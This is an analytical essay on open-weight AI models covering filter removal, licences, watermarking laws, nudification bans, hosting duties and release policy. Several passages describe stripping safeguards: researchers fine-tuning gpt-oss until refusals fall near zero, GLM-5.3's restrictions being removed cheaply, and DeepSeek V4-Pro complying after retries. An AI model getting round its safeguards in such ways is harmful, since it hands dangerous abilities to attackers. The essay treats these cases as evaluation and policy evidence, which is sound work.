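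Users also react to how a model refuses. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that participants reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial answers. The style of the response explained about 22% of the variation in their ethical judgements, and the user's intent explained less than 0.1%. A developer might therefore reduce resentment by changing how a model declines, at almost no runtime cost. But this user study measured opinions, and annoyed users don't always replace a model.

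### Users who never choose

Both explanations assume that the user made a decision. Suppose that 20% of a program's users ever look at the filter setting, and that 70% of those want the filter off. If the program starts with the filter on, the share who run without it is

$$0.20 \times 0.70 = 14\%.$$

If it starts with the filter off, everyone who never looks at the setting also runs without it:

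$$0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.70 = 94\%.$$

The users want the same things in both cases. The numbers are invented, but they show why a count of unfiltered installations is weak evidence of what people want. An InvokeAI developer remarked in *feat* that people seldom used the filter and watermark, but that doesn't show whether users had rejected these features or never noticed them.

Defaults also affect which language models people use. According to the Dolphin page, Venice made its uncensored model the default for all users. Many presumably chose Venice because it advertises few restrictions, but others may have come for privacy and used the model they were given. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's lead among applications mainly to its default place in a popular model library.

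Runtime cost may have its largest effect through software defaults. When a filter uses so much memory that a program crashes, users complain to the software maker, who can stop the complaints by shipping the program with the filter off. Thousands of people then run the program without a filter because of its memory use, which they never considered themselves. If the filter used less memory, the maker could decide to leave it on, even if users' opinions of it stayed the same.

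### An experiment that could settle it

There is fairly strong evidence that people remove learned refusals because of the restriction, but much weaker evidence that they remove image filters for the same reason. Some people had to remove the filter because their graphics cards had too little memory. The surviving complaints are mostly about blocked pictures, but nobody knows how many people acted for either reason.

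The maker of an image program could test whether users reject the delay or the restriction by recruiting volunteers who agree to report whether their filter is on. The program would randomly assign each volunteer a fast or a slow filter. Both would use the same classifier and threshold, so they would flag the same pictures, but the slow one would add a few seconds per image. Half of each group would get a filter that blocks flagged pictures, and the other half would get one that only labels them. Every filter would start switched on, with the same visible off switch.

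After three months, researchers could measure the effect of delay by comparing the fast and slow groups, and the effect of restriction by comparing the blocking and labelling groups. If many people switched off the slow filter that only labels, delay alone would be enough to make people remove a filter. If people switched off the fast and slow blocking filters equally often, making filters faster would do little to keep them on.

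The experiment would not need to be large. Suppose 20% of the fast group and 25% of the slow group switch the filter off. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.75)}{(0.25 - 0.20)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

people, or 2,180 in total. Memory would need a separate trial among owners of small cards, with one version of the filter that fits easily beside the model and one that barely fits.

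Volunteers who let a program report their settings are unlikely to include many people who plan to make fake nudes of a classmate. The experiment would therefore measure how ordinary users respond to runtime cost and restriction. The users who do the most harm could respond differently.

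## Licences, marking rules and duties on hosting sites

In the rule for removal, the expected penalty $s$ is close to zero on a private computer because nobody sees the user switch off a filter. Developers and lawmakers have tried to change this with licence terms, marking laws, bans on certain tools and duties on the websites that host models. A huge fine does little if people are very unlikely to be caught, so it matters who has to obey each rule, who could notice a breach and what happens then.

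### Licences that ask for a filter

Black Forest Labs released three of its five FLUX.2 image models under its *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which lets people use, modify and share the models free of charge for research, hobbies and other unpaid purposes. Each user must either maintain a content filter against unlawful or infringing images, or make sure that images are reviewed before anyone displays or distributes them.

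The company says its licences require filters, but the second option is looser. A hobbyist who looks over each picture before posting it arguably complies without running a filter or incurring any runtime cost. Someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it on their own disk might not break the review condition either, but they would break a separate clause that forbids using the model to generate unlawful content, including non-consensual intimate images.

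The licence also forbids users from removing the model's protections or enabling functions that the model disables. This ban probably covers an add-on that restores nudity. The same restrictions apply to modified versions. Any breach ends the licence automatically, and the user must then stop using the model. Users also agree to cover the company's losses from legal claims, including claims that arise because they didn't install a required filter.

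These terms are strict, but ending a licence withdraws permission without removing the file from the user's disk. Even if the company learned of a breach on a private computer, it would probably spend more on suing a hobbyist than it would recover.

Business customers are easier to hold to their terms. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX [dev] Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025) offer the same choice between filtering and review, but the customer must pay fees and report usage, such as the number of images generated. The company can require a particular filter or order the customer to delete the model. A count of images doesn't show whether a filter checked them, and the company says in the terms that it has no control over the customer's filtering. Still, anyone can test a public app by typing in a few prompts, and an owner who breaks the terms puts their business at risk.

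Black Forest Labs says it monitors the open developer community for misuse, sends takedown requests and may ban offenders. It does not say how many requests it has sent or how often websites complied, so there is no way to tell whether the licence has led anyone to turn a filter back on.

Users who want to avoid the filter requirement can choose one of the two smallest FLUX.2 models, known as klein 4B, whose Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable and has no such requirement. They are also the easiest FLUX.2 models to run at home, because each one's weights take up 8 GB at 16-bit precision, compared with 18 GB for the 9-billion-parameter klein models.

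### California's hidden mark

Marking laws are meant to help people recognise AI-made pictures, not to stop anyone from making them. California's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), in operation since 2 August 2026, requires the provider of a generative AI system to put a "latent disclosure", or hidden mark, into the images, video and audio it produces. The mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. The provider must also offer a free tool that reads the mark. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't cover text.

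In its original form, the Act required providers to oblige licensees by contract to keep the hidden mark working. A provider that learned a licensee had disabled the mark had to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

In June 2026, GitHub joined Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla in objecting to SB 1000, a draft California amendment that kept the requirement to revoke licences. Open-source licences are designed to be perpetual and irrevocable, so that people who build on someone else's work know nobody can withdraw it. The coalition asked the state to accept a notice in the documentation instead, as the EU does.

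Kühn (2026) rejected this argument on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software non-profit, in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. Some open-source licences, such as the MIT licence, let people who pass on the software add their own terms, and others, such as the GPL, already end for anyone who breaks their conditions. Kühn also noted that GitHub hadn't named any AI system that the law would stop people from distributing.

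The coalition's objection has merit for models like klein 4B, because a developer can't revoke an Apache licence. A developer could add a marking condition, as Kühn suggests, but users would then lose the dependable permission that makes such licences attractive. The objection is weak for Black Forest Labs' other FLUX.2 models, whose licence is revocable and ends automatically after any breach.

California enacted SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. The text published by CalMatters (2026) differs from the July draft that Kühn quoted.

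| | Original Act | Draft of July 2026 | Law since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a provider | Makers of systems with over 1 million monthly users | Makers of any publicly accessible system | Makers of any publicly accessible system |
| What the provider does when licensing | Requires by contract that the mark keeps working | Makes compliance a licence term and reserves a right to terminate | Tells licensees about their legal duties |
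| What it does on learning of a breach | Revokes the licence within 96 hours | Terminates within 72 hours | Terminates or sends a notice within 72 hours |
| What the licensee must do next | Stop using the system | Stop using or sharing it, including copies | After a notice, repair it or stop within 96 hours, and report back |

The open-source developers got the main change they wanted, because a provider can now send a notice and leave the licence in place, but they did not get the documentation-only rule they had asked for. If the licensee sends no report, or reports that it took neither action, the provider has to inform the state's Attorney General. It can take up to 168 hours (72 + 96), or one week, to get from discovery to that stage. Small developers are also worse off, because the old threshold of 1 million users had exempted them, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency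 Requirements* (2026) explains.

The new procedure applies only when a provider knows that an "identifiable" licensee has changed the system, and the law explicitly exempts providers from having to monitor or investigate. It therefore barely reaches an anonymous person who downloads an image model and leaves out the watermarking step. Someone who publishes a modified model is easier to find and may now count as a provider too, because the law covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a publicly accessible system. Providers face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a month of non-compliance could cost $150,000. Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue.

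It is also unclear how an open-weight model would comply. The mark should be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, which favours a watermark built into the weights, like the one Fernandez and colleagues trained into an image decoder. However, that decoder puts the same 48 bits into every image. The bits could lead to a web page that names the provider and version, but they can't record when somebody made an image. Recording the time takes extra software that runs with the model, and someone running the model locally can leave it out.

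The law requires this only "to the extent it is technically feasible". A lenient regulator could accept a fixed built-in mark as the most an open model can offer, while a strict one could argue that the full mark is feasible as long as the software stays in place. Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, conceded in a statement printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) that some marking methods don't yet withstand deliberate attacks, or even file compression.

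### Europe's marking code

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty, which also covers text. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

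Companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code, which is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Marking and labelling of AI-generated content*. In the final version, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026), Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues take the view that no single marking technique is good enough for most media. Companies that sign the code therefore put two layers of marking on images, audio, video and documents that can carry metadata.

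One layer is signed metadata, a label attached to the file with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. The other is an invisible watermark in the content itself. A screenshot loses the metadata but may keep the watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so signatories only watermark it, and very short passages are exempt.

Signed metadata works poorly on a home computer because software that signs pictures locally needs the signing key on the user's own machine. A skilled user could copy the key and sign a false label. Bontcheva and colleagues excuse signatories from keeping the key confidential where local use makes that impossible, but once the key is no longer secret, the signature is weak evidence of where a picture came from.

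According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft of the code, from December 2025, suggested that open-weight models should carry marks encoded in the weights during training, to help the companies that build on them. In the final code, model developers are only "encouraged" to watermark at the model level, which the code defines as purely voluntary.

The final wording is also less precise about where the mark is encoded. It describes model watermarking as adding the mark while the system generates its output. That could include text watermarks added by the software that chooses words, so a developer could follow the recommendation with a mark that disappears when someone runs the same weights with different software. A mark encoded in the weights would at least have survived that change.

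Signatories must normally forbid users to strip metadata marks, although the code recognises that nobody can guarantee later users will comply. For open-source releases, signatories need only mention this good practice in the documentation. Under the code, a home user who removes the label from such a model's pictures has therefore only disregarded the documentation. Signatories also promise not to sell or promote tools made for stripping marks, but people who write such tools are unlikely to sign the code.

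### Bans on undressing tools and abuse-image generators

Some newer laws apply to the tool or its abusive use. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. A small firm with a turnover of €500,000 would face at most €35,000, while a large firm with a turnover of €1 billion could face €70 million.

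The ban applies to a provider whose system is intended for making such images. Under the wording quoted by Jarovsky, it also applies if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably. An undressing website is a simple case, but the second test could also cover general image-editing apps. The AI Forensics study found that few of the popular ones on Hugging Face checked their outputs at all.

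The ban is harder to apply to open-weight image models. Loading a ready-made add-on takes only a download and a few clicks, but it changes the model, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it is a significant modification. A filter that anyone can switch off is hardly a reliable way to prevent misuse. The safeguards must also be able to "correct observed or reported misuse", which a developer can't do in copies that people have already downloaded. But the ban concerns AI systems, and a developer who publishes only weights may argue that it has supplied a model, not a system. The ban is only days old, so the courts have not settled any of these questions.

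The ban on use applies only to a "deployer" who uses a system for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses a system at home to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph therefore seems to fall outside the Act, leaving the case to national criminal law.

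Britain targets private users more directly. It was already a crime there to make or possess realistic computer-made images of child abuse. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, set out a further offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to produce such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. In December 2025, ministers announced plans to ban undressing tools too.

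Police can enforce a possession offence without seeing the model run, because they can search a seized computer for the file, just as they search for images. The offence suits the add-on models that the Internet Watch Foundation found on abuse forums. It doesn't cover someone who only runs an ordinary image model without a filter, because that model wasn't adapted for abuse.

The main federal law in the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps victims once an image is circulating, but it doesn't apply to images that stay on the maker's computer. The removal duty also doesn't seem to cover an add-on for making fake nudes of a particular senator, since the add-on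 is a file of numbers, not an intimate image.

American officials can also pursue the people who run undressing services. A 2024 lawsuit in San Francisco, cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, targets the operators of undressing websites. According to the committee, people visited such sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year. Sites that need that many visitors have to be easy to find, so the authorities can readily locate them too.

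### Hosting sites and surviving copies

From 1 January 2027, California will also regulate the sites from which people download models. The *AI Transparency Act* defines a hosting platform as a site or app that offers a generative system's source code or weights for download. Such a platform may not knowingly make available a system that doesn't place the hidden mark. SB 1000 left this duty unchanged. On a strict reading, Hugging Face would have to stop offering Californians many older image models, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose watermark was a separate step outside the weights.

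A hosting site's liability depends heavily on the word "knowingly". *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, an August 2026 commentary on the draft, predicted that lawyers would probably advise sites to apply a blanket filter, block visitors from California or require uploaders to declare that their models comply, rather than examine each model carefully. The word also discourages sites from testing their models, because testing gives them the knowledge that makes them liable. Researchers, journalists and rival developers could counter this by sending a site specific reports, after which it could no longer claim not to know.

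So far, Civitai and Hugging Face have mostly acted under their own rules and in response to outside pressure, which came from payment companies for Civitai and from journalists for Hugging Face. Black Forest Labs credits both sites with improving their moderation, but it needs their cooperation and so has a reason to praise them. Users still moved thousands of Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face.

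Copies survive partly because copying is normal and usually allowed. The FLUX non-commercial licence, for example, lets anyone redistribute the weights for unpaid purposes if they include the licence text, and a user has posted a copy of the 9-billion-parameter klein model on Hugging Face with that text. A moderator therefore can't treat a second copy as suspicious in itself, and someone has to notice that a particular copy has lost its safeguards or serves an unlawful purpose.

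Suppose a site finds and deletes each unlawful copy with probability $q$, independently of the others. If there are $n$ copies, the chance that at least one survives is

$$1 - q^n.$$

With $q = 0.9$, a single copy has a 10% chance of surviving. With ten copies, roughly the number per model for the most copied producer in the 10a Labs survey, the chance that at least one survives is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$. Moderation that removes 90% of copies can therefore still leave most such models available.

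Even so, a surviving copy may be hard to find. If takedowns leave a model only on an obscure forum, a determined offender can still get it, but a curious teenager probably won't. In the removal rule, takedowns increase $r$, the effort of getting a model without safeguards, mainly for less determined people.

### Who has enough control to be held responsible

Slater wants legal duties to depend on who has knowledge and control, and objects that many technology laws assume one company makes a product, distributes it and supervises its use, which is seldom true of open-source software. Slater asks for tailored rules rather than an exemption for everything open, and cites the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, as an example. The Act largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity and sets lighter rules for certain organisations that look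 after open-source projects.

Developers can't control downloaded copies of their models, which is a strong argument against making them answer for every copy. Revoking the licence of an unknown person in another country doesn't change anything on that person's computer. A volunteer who maintains an image program in the evenings can't investigate its users. If the law punished such people for what they can't control, the careful ones would stop publishing, while anonymous uploaders would continue.

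The argument is much weaker against duties on hosting sites. A site controls its own servers, can delete a file within minutes, and often knows which account uploaded it. Supporters of such duties can also reply that they need to reach only a few parties. Most people get their models from a handful of large sites and from the libraries built into popular programs for home use, and three accounts published about half of the repackaged language models that 10a Labs counted. This concentration undermines the calculation's assumption of independence, because closing one large account removes hundreds of copies at once.

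A repackager banned from a hosting site can start again within days, because new accounts are free and repackaging is largely automated. Some sites will operate from countries that don't enforce these rules. A site that deletes too broadly will also remove models that people need for lawful work, such as analysing a real cyberattack that hosted models had refused to help with. Requiring removal only after a specific and credible report would prevent some of these deletions, but a harmful model would stay online until someone reported it.

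Hosting sites, like developers, have no access to users' private computers. A site can generate test images with a model and check them for a mark, or reject an add-on whose description advertises undressing. It can't see whether someone who downloads an approved model runs it with a filter. Duties on hosting sites can help keep built-in safeguards in circulation and make abusive models harder to find, but they can't ensure that users run a separate filter.

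## Deciding on release when safeguards may be removed

A developer cannot control downloaded copies of a model, so the decision to publish its weights has to allow for everything that people may later do to them. A sensible principle is to judge an open release by what the model can do with its removable safeguards off.

A company that hosts a model can count its filters as protection because it runs them itself. In an open release, filters provide very little protection against deliberate misuse, and learned refusal provides only slightly more. Filtering the training data provides more protection than either. A developer can estimate how much by retraining the model with the resources a realistic attacker would have, then measuring how much harmful capability it regains.

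### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether attackers could train the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. A model at the High level in biology gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

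*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers on an open-weight model. They assumed a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing time but could not have trained such a model from scratch. With further training, the researchers brought the model's refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% and kept its general ability. They also trained it to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and separately at hacking.

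One of the biology tests shows why the safeguards had to be off. Experts scored about 20% on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored higher than the experts. Testing only the released version would have measured only its willingness to answer. However, even the modified version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. That shortfall is more reassuring than a refusal, because the researchers had already tried to eliminate it through training.

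The baseline was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than an open model from DeepSeek. The extra training in hacking made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and on simulated networks all the models failed completely unless they got hints.

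OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to release.

This is fairly strong evidence about what attackers could do in 2025, since few of them could match OpenAI's training methods. But the researchers had limited specialised training data, used simple tools, and didn't try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Much of the improvement in biology came from the browser, so a worst-case test has to add tools as well as remove safeguards. Tools also keep improving after a release, so someone can now connect the same gpt-oss weights to better software than the testers had.

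In 2026, outside organisations ran similar tests on models that were already public. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's restrictions, and AISI ran hacking tests on open models and found that safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts. Such tests help defenders prepare but come too late to influence the release.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. If $H(E)$ is the expected harm when people can use the existing set of models and tools $E$, and $m$ is the new model, then

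$$M = H(E + m) - H(E).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of cyberattack.

| What the attackers can use | Success rate | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Existing open models and other tools | 2% | 200 |
| The same, plus the new model with its refusals intact | 2% | 200 |
| The same, plus the new model with its refusals removed | 5% | 500 |

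The marginal risk is 300 attacks a year. A developer that tested only the version it meant to publish would have estimated that risk at zero.

The answer also depends on what counts as already available. If a hosted model has the same ability as the new one, the release adds nothing only if attackers can get past the hosted model's safeguards. If they do so often enough to raise their success rate from 2% to 3%, the starting point is 300 attacks, and the release adds 200. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper limit on what someone could get out of a closed model with clever prompts. As hosted safeguards improve, attackers get less out of closed models, so a comparison with that upper limit understates the marginal risk of an open release by more.

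Small marginal risks can also add up across releases. If six developers publish slightly better models, and each one raises the success rate by half a percentage point, the rate climbs from 2% to 5%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added only 50 attacks a year, but together they added 300. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend considering absolute risk too. In practice, this means setting a level of ability above which a developer won't publish a model, whatever its competitors have released.

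Test scores can miss part of the marginal risk, because a cheaper model with the same score may lead to many more attacks. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed one, on hacking tasks that both always solved. The average cost per task was $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, so $100 would pay for about 357 such tasks with the first and eight with the second.

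### A lag of four to seven months

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. The estimate for models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months. AISI matched each open model with the closed models that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The higher figure comes from longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

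The estimate covers only hacking, and the lag can be quite different in other areas. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI that estimated the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI also cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. But GLM-5.3, which appeared about four months later, in August, came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests, so the lag apparently stayed short.

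A hosted model's safeguards keep its abilities away from attackers only until an open model matches it. In the invented example, suppose the hosted safeguards work perfectly and prevent the extra 300 attacks a year. If an equally capable open model appears six to ten months later, the safeguards will have prevented 150 to 250 attacks by then, or 100 to 175 if the lag is four to seven months.

As open models approach closed ones, marginal risk becomes concentrated in the first open model to reach a new level of ability. Its release ends the period when only hosted services have that ability, cutting short defenders' time to prepare. A similar model released a month later adds much less risk. When open models were far behind, defenders had long known about the abilities of even the leading one.

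The short lag also gives developers an excuse. A company can say that its release only brings the harm forward slightly, because someone else will publish an equally capable model within months. This may be correct for one company, but if every leading developer reasons this way, together they cause the harm that each treats as inevitable.

### Ways to release a model

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access between fully open and fully closed, chosen based on evidence about safety. The main options differ in who pays for the safeguards and what people give up.

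| Option | Who pays for safeguards | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The developer for built-in ones, and users for any they add | Monitoring, central fixes and the ability to withdraw the model |
| Release after a delay | The developer or host during the delay, then as for full release | Some weeks or months of open use, and later the same control |
| Smaller or data-filtered version | Mostly the developer, before release | Ability, including for people with good reasons to need it |
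| Vetted access | The host, which also has to check applicants | Privacy, and access for people who can't get approval |
| Hosting only | The host, which can pass the cost on in its prices | Private use, freedom to modify the model, and research that needs the weights |

Full release makes the most sense for models that could do little serious harm even with all their safeguards removed. For these models, it hardly matters that users rarely install a filter. A medium-sized model that drafts letters and summarises contracts may pose little risk of serious harm in hacking or biology, but an image model of the same size can still make fake nudes.

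Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release.

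The two-week delay did little to strengthen the safeguards, since Anthropic later removed them for about $1,200. It could still have helped defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had the model. But two weeks is very little time, because someone has to write each repair and then everyone who uses the affected software has to install it. Z.ai could have made the release date depend on how many serious flaws had been repaired. A delay is less useful for biological risks, because protecting people against a new virus takes longer than the weeks in which a software company can fix a flaw.

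A smaller model is cheaper to run, and its size is a safeguard that users can't switch off, because they can't easily train it to match a much larger model. But size is a less dependable limit than it used to be. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

Vetted access suits work that could cause harm if misused, such as testing real attack code. The host keeps logs and can stop serving a customer who turns out to have lied. But the customer needs approval before an emergency and has to trust the host with sensitive material. Vetted access could have helped Hugging Face analyse the July break-in, but only if the company had arranged it beforehand and had been willing to send evidence of the attack to another firm.

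A company that hosts a model without releasing its weights keeps control of every safeguard, but it rules out much outside research. AISI's Model Transparency team, for example, does work that needs access to weights. Hosting also leaves customers dependent on a company that can change its prices or withdraw the model.

A developer can combine these options, for instance by hosting its most capable model, giving vetted security teams access to a version with fewer restrictions, and publishing the weights of a smaller model for everyone else. Users then get most of the everyday benefits of open weights, and the most dangerous abilities stay in the hosted model, where the developer runs the safeguards.

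### The open letter and the replies

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. Reports suggested that some US officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft and others responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported 25 signatories on the day it appeared, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by early August; OpenAI and Google signed late.

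The signatories argue that open weights lower prices, encourage competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. On safety, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find weaknesses in open models. They add that closed models can also be stolen or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they reject prohibition.

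Many of the signatories have a commercial interest because they sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models. Their argument about defenders is still good, as the Hugging Face case shows. The comparison with open-source software is weaker. People running a web server with a known flaw want the repair because they are the potential victims, but when someone finds a way to misuse an AI model, the people who keep the old copy may be the ones who want to misuse it. Public scrutiny therefore does more to improve future models than to protect people from those already released.

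Anthropic didn't sign the open letter. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (Constantin, 2026) lists two further requests, for export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and the open letter defends it as a normal and useful technique.

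Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, replied that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good", and pointed out that the company has never released an open-weight model. Anthropic does stand to gain if open competitors face more obstacles, but whether equal testing would amount to a ban depends on the details. If a hosted model is tested with its filters running and an open model without them, the open model will fail at a lower level of ability. This puts open developers at a disadvantage, but the tests match the conditions in which people will use the two models. Testing both with their filters on would be equal on paper, but a regulator would learn very little about the open model.

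Two proposals from autumn 2026 are meant to produce both more open models and more safety. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving the leading AI companies a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the theft of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each one passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal could work well if the evaluators test with safeguards off and can delay a release. A fixed schedule would put pressure on them to approve models on time.

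In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the US government should promise tens of billions of dollars, paid only on delivery, for American open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. This would strengthen developers' weak incentive to protect third parties. Hedlin also argues that if the United States gave up on open models, the rest of the world would use Chinese ones that may be less safe. But the money would buy little protection if the safety standard gave credit for refusals that a user could remove in an afternoon.

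Developers who publish weights often say that safety depends on deployment as well as on the model. OpenAI, Meta and Black Forest Labs all tell deployers to add their own protections. This is right for accidents and everyday errors. Whether a chatbot gives hospital patients bad advice depends heavily on the hospital's instructions, filters and staff, and it would be unfair to judge the model as if every hospital ran it carelessly. Deliberate misuse is different because the attacker chooses the deployment. A criminal can misuse the weights no matter how many hospitals deploy them carefully, so for this kind of harm a developer has to plan for the worst deployment that is likely to occur.

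### European duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Act has an exception for models under a free and open-source licence. This exception covers the first two duties, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

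The exception does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Even if they publish the weights, developers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

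The larger gpt-oss model probably falls below the threshold. It took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. If each processor managed about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the total was

$$2.1 \times 10^6 \times 3{,}600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 3 \times 10^{24},$$

or about a third of the threshold. On this estimate, the Act's presumption would not have required OpenAI's worst-case tests. Training computation is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do with its safeguards off.

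The rules also have little effect on people who remove safeguards. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

### American proposals

The United States has no federal law that sets safety standards for publishing weights, but Congress has several proposals. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described negotiations over a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block certain releases. Companies could challenge a decision in court. That draft would have overridden state AI laws.

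Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three later proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none of which would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does in effect. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three.

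Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. In her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

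If the evaluators tested an open-weight model only with its refusals and filters in place, they could approve one that becomes dangerous within days of release. Liability is harder to apply. Holding developers responsible for copies that strangers have retrained would make almost any capable open release too risky, but excusing them completely would remove the incentive to build safeguards that are hard to take out. A reasonable compromise would hold developers liable for modifications that were cheap and foreseeable at the time of release.

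Open models should not be exempt from testing before release, even though some advocates of American ones might prefer an exemption to help them compete with Chinese models. A regulator that misses a problem in a hosted model can order the company to fix it, but a problem found in an open model after release can't be fixed in the copies people have already downloaded.

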